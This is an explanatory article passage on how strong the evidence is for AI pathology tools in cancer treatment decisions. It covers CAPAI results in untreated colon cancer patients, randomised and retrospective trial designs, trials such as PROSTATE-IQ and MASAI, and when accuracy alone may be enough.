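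### What untreated patients can show

CAPAI combines a deep-learning score from colon cancer slides with the tumour's stage and the number of lymph nodes examined. The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification* reports a test of it on 453 patients from 65 Dutch hospitals. All had stage III or high-risk stage II cancer, for which guidelines recommend chemotherapy. None received chemotherapy, although all were under 70 and fit enough for it.

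| CAPAI group | Patients | Had not died of the cancer after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 215 | 93.7% |
| Intermediate risk | 156 | 87.5% |
| High risk | 82 | 60.4% |

Untreated patients are useful because chemotherapy can't have caused their good results. Preventing every cancer death in the low-risk group could have raised three-year survival by at most 6.3 percentage points. If chemotherapy multiplied the death rate by 0.8, as in the earlier example, it would have prevented one death per 81 patients over those three years. Some patients would reasonably decline chemotherapy for that chance of benefit.

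However, these patients weren't typical. Arsela Prelaj, the oncologist who discussed the study at the conference, noted that doctors may have withheld chemotherapy from people who seemed to be at lower risk. If so, low-risk patients who would normally get chemotherapy might do worse without it than these 215 did. Three years is also short, and patients who were still alive counted as successes even if their cancer had returned.

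The researchers suggest that CAPAI could help doctors spare low-risk patients chemotherapy and intensify treatment for high-risk ones. The data support the first suggestion better than the second. The high death rate among high-risk patients shows that they need better treatment, but nobody in the study had chemotherapy, so the study can't show that it would have helped them. The researchers say CAPAI needs prospective validation before doctors use it.

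### Three ways to design the trial

A trial can randomly assign patients to care guided by the test or to usual care. This measures the test's full effect on outcomes, including cases where doctors ignore the result, but it takes a very large number of patients when the test changes few treatments. In the thousand-patient example, suppose nobody in usual care has chemotherapy and everyone with the feature has it in the guided group. The other 760 patients get the same treatment in either group, so the death rates differ only slightly, at 11.7% with usual care and 11.0% with guided care. The trial would need about 54,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

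The guided group can also do better only because more of its patients receive chemotherapy. If chemotherapy helps everyone equally, this will happen even if the test picks those patients at random.

Researchers can instead test everyone and randomise the treatment within each marker group. To learn whether to give chemotherapy to patients with the feature, they would need to test about 17,000 patients and randomise the roughly 4,000 who have it. To show that the feature predicts who benefits, they must also randomise chemotherapy among patients without it. Detecting a difference in benefit between the two groups, known as an interaction, would take about 25,000 patients.

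Trials of gene tests have used this approach. ASTRO's *First-of-its-kind genomic test predicts benefit from hormone therapy added to radiation* (2025) describes BALANCE, a trial of the hormone drug apalutamide in recurrent prostate cancer. The drug greatly reduced recurrence and metastasis in patients with one tumour subtype but did not help the rest. By contrast, PREDICT-RT, which has enrolled 2,478 men, tests a different treatment change in each group. According to MedPath's *PREDICT-RT Trial Completes Enrollment*, men with low scores have 12 or 24 months of androgen deprivation therapy, and men with high scores have standard treatment with or without apalutamide. The results should help guide treatment in both groups, but comparing them won't show whether the score predicts who benefits from either change.

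The quickest design applies the test to stored slides from a finished randomised trial, as Spratt's team did. The outcomes are already known, so an answer takes months instead of a decade. But researchers can also easily try many models on the same trial and publish only the one that worked. To prevent this, they should lock the model and write down the analysis before seeing any results, then repeat the analysis in a second trial. Slides also go missing. Of the 1,974 eligible patients in RTOG 9408, the team could use slides from 1,594.

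Two pancreatic cancer models show why the source of the data matters. The ASCO Post's *AI Biomarker May Guide Adjuvant Chemotherapy in Resected Pancreatic Cancer* covers PANCprAId, which identified groups that benefited differently from two regimens in a finished randomised trial. The ASCO Post's *Computational Histology Artificial Intelligence Powered Biomarker for Selection of Chemotherapy* covers another model, which had a significant interaction (P = .005 for overall survival) in patients whose doctors had chosen the treatment. Its developers used propensity weighting to make the treatment groups resemble each other on recorded characteristics. Weighting can't balance unrecorded ones, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looked frail, so the second model's smaller P value doesn't make its evidence stronger.

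### The randomised evidence up to December 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published randomised trial showing that patients live longer or better because a pathologist used modern AI to read their slides. The best evidence so far comes from models tested on data from trials that randomised treatments, such as RTOG 9408. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls such studies promising but not yet fully ready for deployment, partly because many are retrospective.

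At least one randomised trial built around an AI pathology test, PROSTATE-IQ, is under way. Researchers use the ArteraAI test to sort men whose prostate cancer has returned after surgery into risk groups. Artera says the low-risk men are randomly assigned to six months of androgen deprivation therapy or to apalutamide alone. The researchers plan to enrol 120 men, according to MedPath's *Phase 3 PROSTATE-IQ Trial Launches to Reduce Hormone Therapy Burden*. That may be enough to compare side effects, but far too few to compare survival.

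Older software for reading cervical smears has had much larger trials. In Finland, Anttila, Pokhrel and colleagues followed 503,391 women for cervical cancer and death (*Cervical cancer patterns with automation-assisted and conventional cytological screening*, 2011). They could run the trial because they built it into the national screening programme. In Manchester, England, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues randomised women to manual reading or to both manual and automation-assisted reading. They compared how well each approach detected disease, which takes less time than following women for cancer and death.

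Radiologists have shown that large trials are possible with modern AI too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises the MASAI trial, which randomised 105,915 Swedish women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The higher detection rate is encouraging, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

### When weaker evidence may be enough

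Developers can fairly object that outcome trials take too long. UBC News' *Genomic test co-invented by UBC researchers* (2026) reports on OPTIMA, a trial of a breast cancer gene test in more than 4,400 patients. Patients aged 40 and over with low scores did almost equally well with and without chemotherapy, so the test could spare many people a harsh treatment. But this result took two decades of research, and few developers would leave software unchanged for that long.

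Pathologists also use many features that were never tested in such a trial. According to IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, Pap smears came into wide use before randomised trials were standard, and the early evidence for them came from cohort studies, case-control studies and disease statistics. Doctors recommend ADT more strongly for men in higher prostate cancer risk groups, although Spratt's team says those groups don't predict who benefits from it.

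This reply is somewhat persuasive, but the Pap smear is too favorable a comparison. Screening reduced cervical cancer so much that the change was visible in whole populations. The effect of a test that averts two deaths per 1,000 patients would never be visible at that scale. The prostate risk groups are easier to defend, because if ADT has the same relative effect in everyone, men at higher risk gain more from it, as in the thousand-patient example. That argument requires trials showing that the treatment works, and ADT has them.

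How much evidence a feature needs should depend on how doctors will use it. If software only replaces a pathologist's measurement in a decision that trials have already tested, close agreement with pathologists around the treatment cut-off may be enough, because nearly the same patients will get the drug. The lymphocyte scores in the APHINITY trial would not meet this standard, because pathologists and AI disagreed too often about which tumours had high scores. Accuracy may also be enough when a laboratory can check the finding directly, as with an antibody stain for cancer cells in a lymph node, and doctors already know how to treat it. A feature that only prompts a second look at the slide needs even less evidence, because a mistake would do little harm.

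Doctors need randomised data before they use a new feature to justify giving a patient a toxic drug or withholding one that works. For TAF and SARIFA, the quickest source would be stored slides from trials that compared chemotherapy with surgery alone. QUASAR, which made that comparison in colorectal cancer, is an obvious candidate. Researchers have already used it to test whether the amount of stroma in a tumour predicts benefit from the drug fluorouracil, and found that it did not.
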